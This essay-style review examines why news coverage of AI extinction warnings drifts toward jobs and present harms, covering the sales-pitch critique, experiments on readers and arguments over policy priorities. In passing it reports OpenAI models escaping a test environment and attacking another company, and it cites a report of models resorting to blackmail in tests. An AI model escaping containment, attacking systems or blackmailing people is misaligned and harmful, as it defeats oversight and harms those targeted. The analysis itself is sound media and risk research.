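If executives spend their interviews talking about products, reporters who depend on them will write about products. This kind of coverage can therefore arise without editors avoiding the subject of extinction. Brennen and colleagues thought British coverage even encouraged people to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem", which is close to the optimistic half of an extreme forecast.

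If reporters follow their industry sources, they should also report extinction warnings when company leaders issue them, and they have done so at least twice. Large outlets put the word "extinction" in their headlines after company heads signed the May 2023 statement. In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI development because of the danger to humanity, and the story again received prominent coverage.

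Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. His example is an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* with Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent it. When Hinton called a chance of extinction above 10 percent "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god" instead of asking how anyone arrives at such a number.

### The sales-pitch argument

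Journalists have suspected for years that extreme warnings about AI are marketing. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recounts a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* piece in which Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI didn't need to worry about scaring off customers, because it was selling "fearsome power".

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that every extinction warning also advertises the technology, even if the speaker is sincere. This is a better argument than the cruder version, which requires executives to be lying. AI companies have spent enormous sums on a technology whose profits remain speculative, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings. Investors have to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful to accept such valuations. In Serazio's account,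 nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, and investors would expect such a machine to be capable of routine office work too.

Lennard (2026) argues in *The Intercept* article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives' beliefs hardly matter, because talk of existential risk is a politically convenient way for them to avoid discussing known harms. The timing looked suspicious, since the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

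Ball thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the men now seem to believe it themselves. If the public accepts the myth, even a frightening warning strengthens the companies' authority, because everyone turns to them for an explanation. Ball therefore thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

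That September, other writers made parts of the same argument. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, both argued that predictions of disaster impress investors. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, went further, describing a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

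But many people who give the same warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which Forlini counted in his favour. Doyle, a British commentator, mentions Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. Sharma quit in February 2026, declared that "the world is in peril" and announced plans to study poetry.

Academics with no product to sell give similar warnings. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of human extinction a corporate stunt, because researchers had worried about it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball's own essay supports Krueger. Its standfirst blames the AI industry for imposing the story, but the people Ball names as giving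 earlier warnings are Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, none of whom gave them as employees of an AI company.

Threatening people is also an odd way to win customers. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman for a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family and might kill them. Serazio's own research on more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies seem to promote usefulness when they pay for airtime. Company leaders don't all talk about doom in interviews either. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has spent years ridiculing "doomers".

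This reply refutes the claim that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots, but it doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because a warning from someone who owns no shares can still raise the price of other people's shares. Smith is writing about customers, while Marx is writing about investors, who might well pay more for a technology that frightens its users. None of these writers measured whether extinction warnings raise or lower what investors will pay. Lennard mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which suggests that the warnings weren't working as a pitch to investors, but other news may have caused the fall.

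Former staff and academics aren't fully independent witnesses either. Torres (2026) complains in *The Media Is Failing Us* that journalists keep interviewing people from a single intellectual movement without explaining the movement to their audiences. Torres belonged to it for ten years. If a large share of the people giving warnings have read Bostrom, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same conclusion independently. It is still some evidence, since people who learn an argument from the same book can all have good reasons for accepting it.

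Even if Serazio is right, AI could still kill everyone. A journalist who accepts Serazio's argument has good reason to mention the speaker's shareholdings, but not to leave out the forecast.

Some journalists openly express this suspicion, but the examples are columns and essays, whose writers tell readers what they are dismissing and why. Lennard, for instance, steers readers towards data centres and military AI only after reporting that executives had warned of an existential risk. Reporters who write ordinary news may choose other stories for the same reason without telling readers, but this is a guess.

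### A record of failed predictions

Technology leaders have made many bad predictions. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to eradicate spam within two years and that Elon Musk once expected a man on Mars within ten. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, a column in *The New World*, Ball (2026) is similarly scornful of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

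Overconfidence of this kind is a good reason to distrust exact dates and percentages from the same people. But Gates and Musk were promising progress, while Coxon and Sharma were warning of danger. And the fact that humanity has survived earlier warnings counts for very little. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years, spread evenly over the period, and another gives it no chance at all. The first forecaster would put the probability of surviving the first three years at $0.9^{0.3}$, or about 97 percent. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should, three years later, give the first forecaster a probability of

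$$\frac{0.97}{0.97 + 1} \approx 0.49$$

So three years of survival have lowered the observer's estimate from 50 percent to 49. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as the date by which AI will do most of a programmer's work, are a better test because people will still be alive to see if they fail.

Past failed predictions also don't explain why a journalist would switch from extinction to unemployment. Jones lists the claim that AI will take our jobs among the predictions that haven't come true, so a journalist who distrusted forecasts because earlier ones failed would distrust both stories.

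### What experts want journalists to write

Many experts have asked for less coverage of extreme forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars, including computer scientists and people who studied literature, media and ethics. Almost all thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, at least for now. Although they disagreed about how likely it was, they agreed that the subject distracted people from what AI could already do. They wanted more stories about everyday uses such as cooking, gardening and care for the elderly, and about fairness and the environment.

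An editor who followed the scholars' advice would have commissioned articles about AI on farms and in hospitals, not about mass unemployment. One scientist found talk of threats to jobs and to human existence equally annoying, because no AI system could do "anything like what most humans can do". That was two years before ChatGPT, and the claim has dated badly. The scholars' advice may help explain why journalists left out extreme forecasts, but it doesn't explain why they wrote about job losses instead, which is what critics of the press complain about.

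Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what these scholars believed about AI stories, not what the stories contained. When asked which stories dominated, the scholars mentioned superintelligence and science fiction more often than job losses, but Vicsek and colleagues found hardly any mentions of superintelligence in three American newspapers a year later. The scholars may have been thinking of films, since their most common example was *The Terminator*.

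Two other experts, Hanna and Bender, urged *Scientific American* readers in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* to focus on how people are using AI to hurt others now. Ball quotes the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of existential threats may obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it to.

The argument that AI companies use future threats to distract people from present ones has reached journalists. A writer for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, reported that some observers suspected this. In a 2023 interview, Columbia Journalism Review then asked the magazine's editor, John Mecklin, whether AI developers who raise the alarm were so different from its founders, who had also worked on the thing they feared. Mecklin replied that the magazine published conflicting views, and pointed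 to "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", an article that its chief executive had co-written for *Newsweek*. The critics had visibly influenced one of the magazine's articles, but extinction stayed on its agenda.

### What readers want

Editors may believe that readers care more about their own jobs and children than about the fate of humanity. Campaigners have tested messages about jobs and child safety on the public, but most of the readership figures that journalists quote suggest that stories about AI doom attract more readers.

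Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that news outlets favor frightening stories because people read them, and she cites readership figures as evidence. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* reported in 2023 that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Microsoft's Kevin Scott said Kevin Roose's account of his unsettling conversation with the company's Bing chatbot was one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times*.

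These three articles are memorable hits rather than a representative sample, and Roose's was about a chatbot that tried to break up his marriage. The *Guardian* comparison is the most precise, but it compares disaster with utopia. To find out whether commercial pressure leads journalists to turn extreme forecasts into familiar concerns, an editor would have to compare an article on extinction with one on layoffs.

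Readers may also be able to connect a forecast with their own lives without any help. Forlini belongs to a group chat with reporters who don't cover technology, and after Coxon's posts one of them, an arts reporter, asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She didn't ask about her job. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) went on to ask whether it was still worth investing in a pension. That headline makes the forecast personal and a little comic, but it isn't domestication, because the joke only works if the reader remembers that everyone might die. (It does get the date wrong, since Evan Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade.)

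### The charge that the press exaggerates doom

Weiss-Blatt thinks the press has a commercial motive to exaggerate and often does. Examples include *Time* magazine's June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and a headline about evil robots that would "rise up like the Terminator". *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) makes a similar accusation about coverage in September 2026. Bode, who writes about technology and the media, argues that doomsday stories let outlets chase clicks and sound fearless without challenging wealth and power, for example by investigating who dismantled the regulators.

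Some of this criticism is fair. Ball describes a CNN interview in which Coxon, asked how AI might cause extinction, pointed to the OpenAI model that had recently hacked another company. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything else to point to. Ball also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at 10 percent. That is slightly too strong, since The Next Web treated the figure carefully, but most outlets repeated it without asking where it came from.

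Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, makes the most useful criticism in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe but had less expertise on some of his other claims, and that the media rarely distinguish between the two kinds of claim. A reporter can make this distinction without deciding whether the forecast is true.

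Bode's version is much less careful. He accused the press of telling the public that software had already gained human-level awareness, and he described Coxon's main concern as software that has become sentient and is thinking about killing people, although Coxon had warned about a superintelligence that companies were racing to build. Bode also wrote that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, while Tenbarge said it was about six weeks, or a few months at most. Marcus, who thinks AI won't kill everyone by 2030, defended Coxon against false claims about his employment and suggested that some of them may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

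Weiss-Blatt advises newsrooms to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. She particularly recommends mentioning effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, and the related rationality community, because wealthy supporters of both have funded much of the work on AI risk. This would give readers useful context, though it would be fair to ask the same questions of people who say AI is safe. Weiss-Blatt also recommends moving beyond "utopia vs. apocalypse". That makes sense for AI coverage as a whole, but a reporter who applied it to an interview about extinction might look for a more moderate angle and end up with a story about jobs.

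Fewer journalists seem to accuse their colleagues of the opposite fault, dismissing the warnings. Doyle comes close when he writes that it is "all too easy" to dismiss them as doom-mongering, and that people jaded by other alarms will do so by instinct, even though many of the warnings come from researchers with formidable credentials. But he is criticising public opinion more than reporters. Forlini complained about Coxon but rejected the view that he had done more harm than good. Some editors published both sides. The news site Zeteo ran an essay by Soares on why the threat is real, and Marx's reply a day later.

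### Testing the explanations against each other

Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in only 6.7 percent of North American articles on AI's harms, which suggests that outlets don't simply publish whatever frightens the most readers. The scholars in Chubb's study thought competition for attention was suppressing stories about ordinary uses of AI, but other researchers found many stories about ordinary uses and products in the newspapers they studied. The pursuit of clicks may affect how editors present extinction stories but not how many they publish. Newspapers can't run the same warning every day, while companies give them new products and layoffs to report every week.

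One would expect reporters who trust their industry sources to pass on an executive's warning of extinction, and those who suspect a sales pitch to attack it. Both happened in September 2026. News reports and television interviews tended to relay the warnings, while columnists tended to accuse the companies of marketing or distraction. Counting news and opinion together would hide this difference.

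Reliance on industry sources has the strongest evidence, because researchers in several countries have counted who and what the articles were about. Journalists' need for events also has good support, from Ramkumar's account, the timing of the coverage, and Chuan and colleagues' finding that most articles were episodic. Plenty of direct evidence shows that some journalists distrust the companies' motives and past predictions, and that experts want different stories, but there is much less evidence that either has changed what news reporters write. The idea that readers prefer familiar concerns is the only one of the six explanations that directly predicts domestication, but it has the least evidence from newsrooms.

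Karen Hao, then at the *Wall Street Journal*, told Weiss-Blatt in an interview that long-term worries about AI grow out of real short-term ones, which will get worse if nobody deals with them. A reporter who believes this could write about biased software after an interview about extinction and see it as an earlier stage of the same story. But Weiss-Blatt was asking journalists why the panic about AI had been so extreme. No one seems to have published a study asking reporters why they interviewed someone about extinction and then wrote about something else.

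## What experiments on readers show

Critics of AI coverage disagree about how it affects readers. Some fear that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, while others fear that stories about jobs and bias leave people unaware of a larger danger. Researchers can test both claims by showing different stories to different groups and comparing their answers afterwards. So far, they have studied the first claim much more than the second.

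### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

The distraction argument, which Hanna and Bender among others have made, assumes that people can only worry so much, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry. If this is right, someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone should care less about biased hiring software.

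Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ only in content.

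Participants then rated various outcomes on up to three measures. Capability meant how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, likelihood meant the chance that it would occur within ten years, and impact meant how significant it would be if it did. The February experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and about all three in June.

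| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential harm | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
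| Capability, immediate harm | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The average rating rose by 0.28 points, the same as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up by one point and the rest had not changed.

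Ratings for immediate harms rose in six of the seven estimates, though only the February rise is statistically significant. In that experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing everyday harms too. If people had only a small, fixed amount of worry to divide among risks, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. On its own, this result would have been highly significant. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. Adjusted for this, the P value is 0.051, just above the threshold. The fall did not recur in June. With the two experiments weighted equally, the average is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which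 is too small to distinguish from chance. The May result was probably a fluke, but the experiments can't rule out a slight fall.

Participants rated immediate harms above existential ones on capability and likelihood. That makes sense, since biased software already exists and most people don't expect humans to go extinct within ten years. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is harder to explain. Perhaps many of them gave high marks to anything that sounded bad, and a scale that stops at ten left little room to rate extinction higher. The impact ratings are poor evidence that people weighed the two dangers and found them equally serious.

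The article's title is firmer than its results, since Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems, which is about right. Arvind Narayanan told the BBC in 2023 that he feared such a distraction. He responded to the article by writing that he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared.

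The experiments also let participants rate every risk highly. A participant could give bias and extinction nine points each, but an editor can't put both at the top of the front page. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

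### Whether near-term stories crowd out extinction

Domestication raises the reverse question of whether stories about jobs or bias make people worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines only about immediate risks and then rate existential ones. They plot that group's ratings, but the article's text gives no estimate of how the headlines changed them.

The distraction result doesn't show whether coverage of near-term harms reduces concern about extinction, because the effect may differ in each direction. Most people can easily picture losing a job, and one headline about extinction is unlikely to make them worry less about it. A belief about extinction that someone picked up from a headline last week might be much easier to weaken. But stories about biased software might also make AI in general seem more dangerous, and so raise concern about extinction.

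Even a clear estimate would only partly test domestication, because the immediate-risk headlines described present harms rather than a journalist's retelling of extinction warnings. A better experiment would use a single interview, like the invented one with the AI chief who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction. One group would read it under the extinction headline, another would read it under the jobs headline, and a third would see only the jobs headline. The researchers would then ask readers what the AI chief had predicted, how likely they thought it was and what governments should do about it.

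The question about what the AI chief predicted may be the most important, because a jobs headline might leave readers unaware of the extinction forecast without changing how worried they are about extinction. An experimenter who measured only worry would then record no effect.

### Campaigners who choose to talk about jobs and children

Like journalists, some advocates put near-term concerns first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners who are worried about extinction to talk to the public about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their two co-authors are from the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All four want the public to demand rules that would reduce the risks of AI, including extinction.

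Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these ideas explains reactions to AI.

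A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested which messages people prefer. It used 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Each participant saw each message about three times.

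Of the six themes, jobs was the strongest on average, followed by children, and existential risk was the weakest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the results when it describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics".

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because people can't call everything important. But it shows only how the messages compare with each other. One theme would still come last even if all 18 messages persuaded people to sign a petition. So the test supports the claim that jobs are a better theme than extinction, but not the paper's stronger claim that messages about existential risk "fail to mobilize concern or action".

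Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can affect the whole theme's score. The mental-health theme scored badly mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real. Without it, people would have picked that theme as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, but three messages can't represent every way of warning people about extinction.

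The researchers' stake in the result deserves some weight, because they had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey and they present the message test as confirmation. But they have no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to fail, since extinction is one of their own worries. They also remark that their conclusion will seem counterintuitive to people in AI safety, who were themselves moved by such warnings.

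The survey is also more than a year old. It took place about eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and before OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked another company. One of the three reasons for expecting extinction warnings to fail, that nobody had experienced anything like a runaway AI, is now weaker. Extinction might still come last in a repeat survey, but the 2025 ranking is no longer a reliable guide to how Americans would respond.

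### How rules about jobs or children could help against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep extinction in mind. They hope for a "spillover", in which anger about a familiar harm leads to rules that also cover extreme harms. Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Politicians who respond to these deaths might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability and protect whistleblowers. The same measures could later help control far more dangerous systems.

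This is a serious answer to the complaint that near-term framing loses the remedy for extreme risks. An inspector who can block the release of a harmful chatbot might also be able to block a more dangerous model. The argument depends on which familiar concern the campaigner picks, because child safety leads naturally to safety testing, while unemployment leads more naturally to benefits and training courses.

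In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs may therefore get the most attention of any theme but still do less than child safety to bring about new rules. The researchers also concede that a campaign about children could go no further than parental controls or age limits.

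If many campaigners take this advice, press coverage will be harder to study. A campaigner who fears extinction will talk about jobs in interviews, and reporters who quote them accurately will produce stories about jobs. A researcher who compared the article with the interview would correctly find no domestication, because the campaigner had already substituted jobs for extinction.

### What longer warnings do

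Several small studies suggest that people respond to extinction warnings when they read or hear more than a headline. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed 350 Americans one of seven real news items each, with 50 people per item, and asked before and after how concerned they were about extinction from AI. Average concern rose 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. The largest rises followed an article in *The Economist* and a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the smallest followed a Fox News video. The group suspects that trust in the outlet explains the difference, but the items also differed in subject, length and speaker.

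In Wilson's pilot study, 52 percent of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. But people are poor judges of how much an article has changed their minds, and they can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, run between January and May 2026. The researchers mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and they found little sign that it does. For comparison, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on models that resorted to blackmail in tests.

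People who read this packet had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society afterward. Hou and colleagues found a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't. Confidence in safety testing also fell, but that result is less secure because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the later questions may have prompted gloomier answers.

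The same packet didn't change people's views on whether AI would replace human workers. This fits the idea that people think about different AI dangers separately, at least to some extent. The result for loss of human control, which is closest to an extreme forecast, was inconclusive. The questions asked before and after the packet again differed, and 97 people may have been too few to show a small change.

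Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an audience that heard the argument for about an hour. On 11 March 2026 Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

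The jump in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

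The audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Neither this survey nor the Existential Risk Observatory's had a control group that hadn't heard the warning, so some of the change may come from politeness or answering the same questions twice. Still, the finding about newcomers is plausible. It matters for the news because most newspaper readers know less about AI risk than a Harvard audience that came to hear about it.

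### Near-term warnings don't always move people either

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that familiar concerns will stir the public. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of Americans that experts expected "transformative AI" to take many jobs by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that among the 2,440 participants, bringing the date closer generally didn't increase concern about losing jobs. Together, the three groups given forecasts were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but no more supportive of retraining schemes, limits on automation or a universal basic income.

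UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than the others. If so, a journalist who replaces a distant danger with one due in two years may lose credibility without gaining urgency. However, the results for the three dates differed only slightly, so this explanation is tentative.

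A warning about AI taking jobs might put people off politics. Christoph Fuchs of the University of Vienna and his colleagues found that people who see AI as replacing human labour are less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*. The researchers then ran experiments in Britain and the United States and concluded that the belief itself damages attitudes to democracy. This is a concern for campaigners who hope that fear for jobs will produce pressure for new laws.

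Experimenters also need to test near-term and extreme dangers separately, which they haven't always done. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, told one group in a single sentence that AI could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity". About 55 percent of that group supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no message. This small difference doesn't show whether readers were reacting to the disruption or to the end of humanity.

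### From one sitting to months of news

All these researchers measured opinions soon after a single article, packet or talk. People follow the news for years, and over that time the effects could build up or vanish.

Suppose a headline raises a reader's rating by 0.28 points, as in the February experiment, and the reader sees one such headline every week. If half of the effect fades each week, and the effects add up, the rating just after each new headline will eventually settle at

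$$0.28 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.56$$

points above where it started, twice what the experiment found. If half of the effect fades each day instead, almost nothing remains by the end of the week, and years of headlines will leave the reader's rating about where it began. An experiment that ends after ten minutes would give the same result in both cases.

By February 2024, many participants, including those in the control groups, must also have seen real news stories about the extinction statement of May 2023 or about Hinton. If the first warning a person hears has the most effect, as the Harvard survey suggests, the experiments were run too late to measure that effect. Existing opinions about jobs and bias may be hard to change for the same reason.

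Participants in an experiment have to read stories about extinction that they could skip in a newspaper. A single session also can't reproduce agenda setting, which depends on the amount of coverage. To study agenda setting, researchers would have to change what people see for weeks or months, for example by paying some of them to follow a news feed with more extinction stories, and then question them again long after the feed had returned to normal.

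Repeated surveys cover the right length of time but can't isolate the effect of the press. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness rose to 34 percent from 7 percent in December 2022, and suggests that both media attention and the rapid progress of AI may have caused the latest rise. Someone who started to worry about extinction after ChatGPT came out may have read a news story about the risk, or may just have used chatbots and noticed how quickly they were improving.

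## Whether coverage distorts policy priorities

News coverage distorts policy if politicians give some danger more or less effort than it deserves, partly because of that coverage. Judging this requires knowing the right order of priorities, and people who disagree about the chance of extinction from AI will disagree about that order too. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten will think the press has badly misled a parliament that spends the whole year on deepfakes, while someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will think so if parliament spends even a week on extinction.

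People on both sides could accept a more modest standard, which compares what politicians do with what they would do if they had read the forecasts and the main objections themselves. Suppose a minister ignores extinction because every article she read about the forecasts was about jobs, but would have acted if she had known what the forecasters said. By this standard, the coverage distorted her priorities. It would also have distorted them if she had rushed out a law because a headline turned "could" into "will". The standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the better-informed minister would have done, but it lets people judge the coverage without first agreeing on whether the forecasts are right.

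Under either standard, a danger's share of news coverage need not match its share of the government's time. Some dangers might deserve a large research budget but very few articles, because little about them changes from week to week.

### The case for present harms

In late June 2023, four weeks after the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, spurs countries to race each other, weakens the case for regulating the industry and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

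These claims concern the effects of talking about extinction, and they could all be true even if the danger is real. The editors also worried that a race between countries would lead to new military technology and catastrophic conflict, which is not an everyday harm.

Hanna and Bender's argument in *Scientific American* is firmer because present harms are certain. Police have already arrested people because facial-recognition software misidentified them. A legislature that regulates such software can also find out within a few years whether the law worked, but it couldn't tell whether a law had prevented extinction. Still, present harms can be certain and much smaller than the uncertain ones.

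Arvind Narayanan has dropped his earlier claim that extinction talk distracts people, and his current argument doesn't depend on it. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), he and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because companies, hospitals and governments change how they work much more slowly than engineers improve models. That would leave time to notice and correct problems. They think people can keep control of AI with monitoring, limited access rights and other safeguards that engineers already use for dangerous systems. They consider estimates of the chance of catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand many kinds of harm, instead of restricting who may develop powerful models.

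Slow adoption is a good reason to expect unemployment to rise gradually. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because in forecasts such as *AI 2027* AI speeds up AI research first, and AI companies can use their own models without waiting for a hospital or a ministry to adopt them. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had also escaped from a test environment, the kind of safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The escape shows that a leading company got such a safeguard wrong, though not that such safeguards can't work.

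### The case for extreme risks

The philosopher Huw Price made *Nature*'s editorial the main target of his essay *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He defends a simple rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget the rule because it has no slogan as catchy as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

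His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its own engineers put the real risk closer to one in 100.

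For AI, Price suggests a stricter comparison with air travel. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or about one per ten million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species.

He also argues that someone who wants to dismiss a warning of extinction needs to be far more certain than someone who wants to investigate it. Hospitals use similar reasoning when they admit many people with harmless chest pain in order to miss very few heart attacks. Price accuses *Nature* of dismissing leading scientists as fearmongers without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, which he calls "little short of reckless".

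One objection to the rule is that it seems to forbid everything, since anybody can invent a tiny chance of a huge disaster. Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities AI researchers give are "very far from tiny". A second objection is that no data support these probabilities. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that because doing nothing is also a choice, people who have to choose can't avoid rough estimates.

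That is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the forecasts, but it is not much help in deciding what to do about them. Funding research into the danger is cheap, so the bar for doing it should be low. Halting AI development would be expensive, and if the warnings were wrong, it could delay medicines that would have saved many lives. Price's rule by itself doesn't account for that harm. He makes a modest recommendation, that the people who study near and distant dangers work together, and calls the split between them "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

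### What a one percent chance implies

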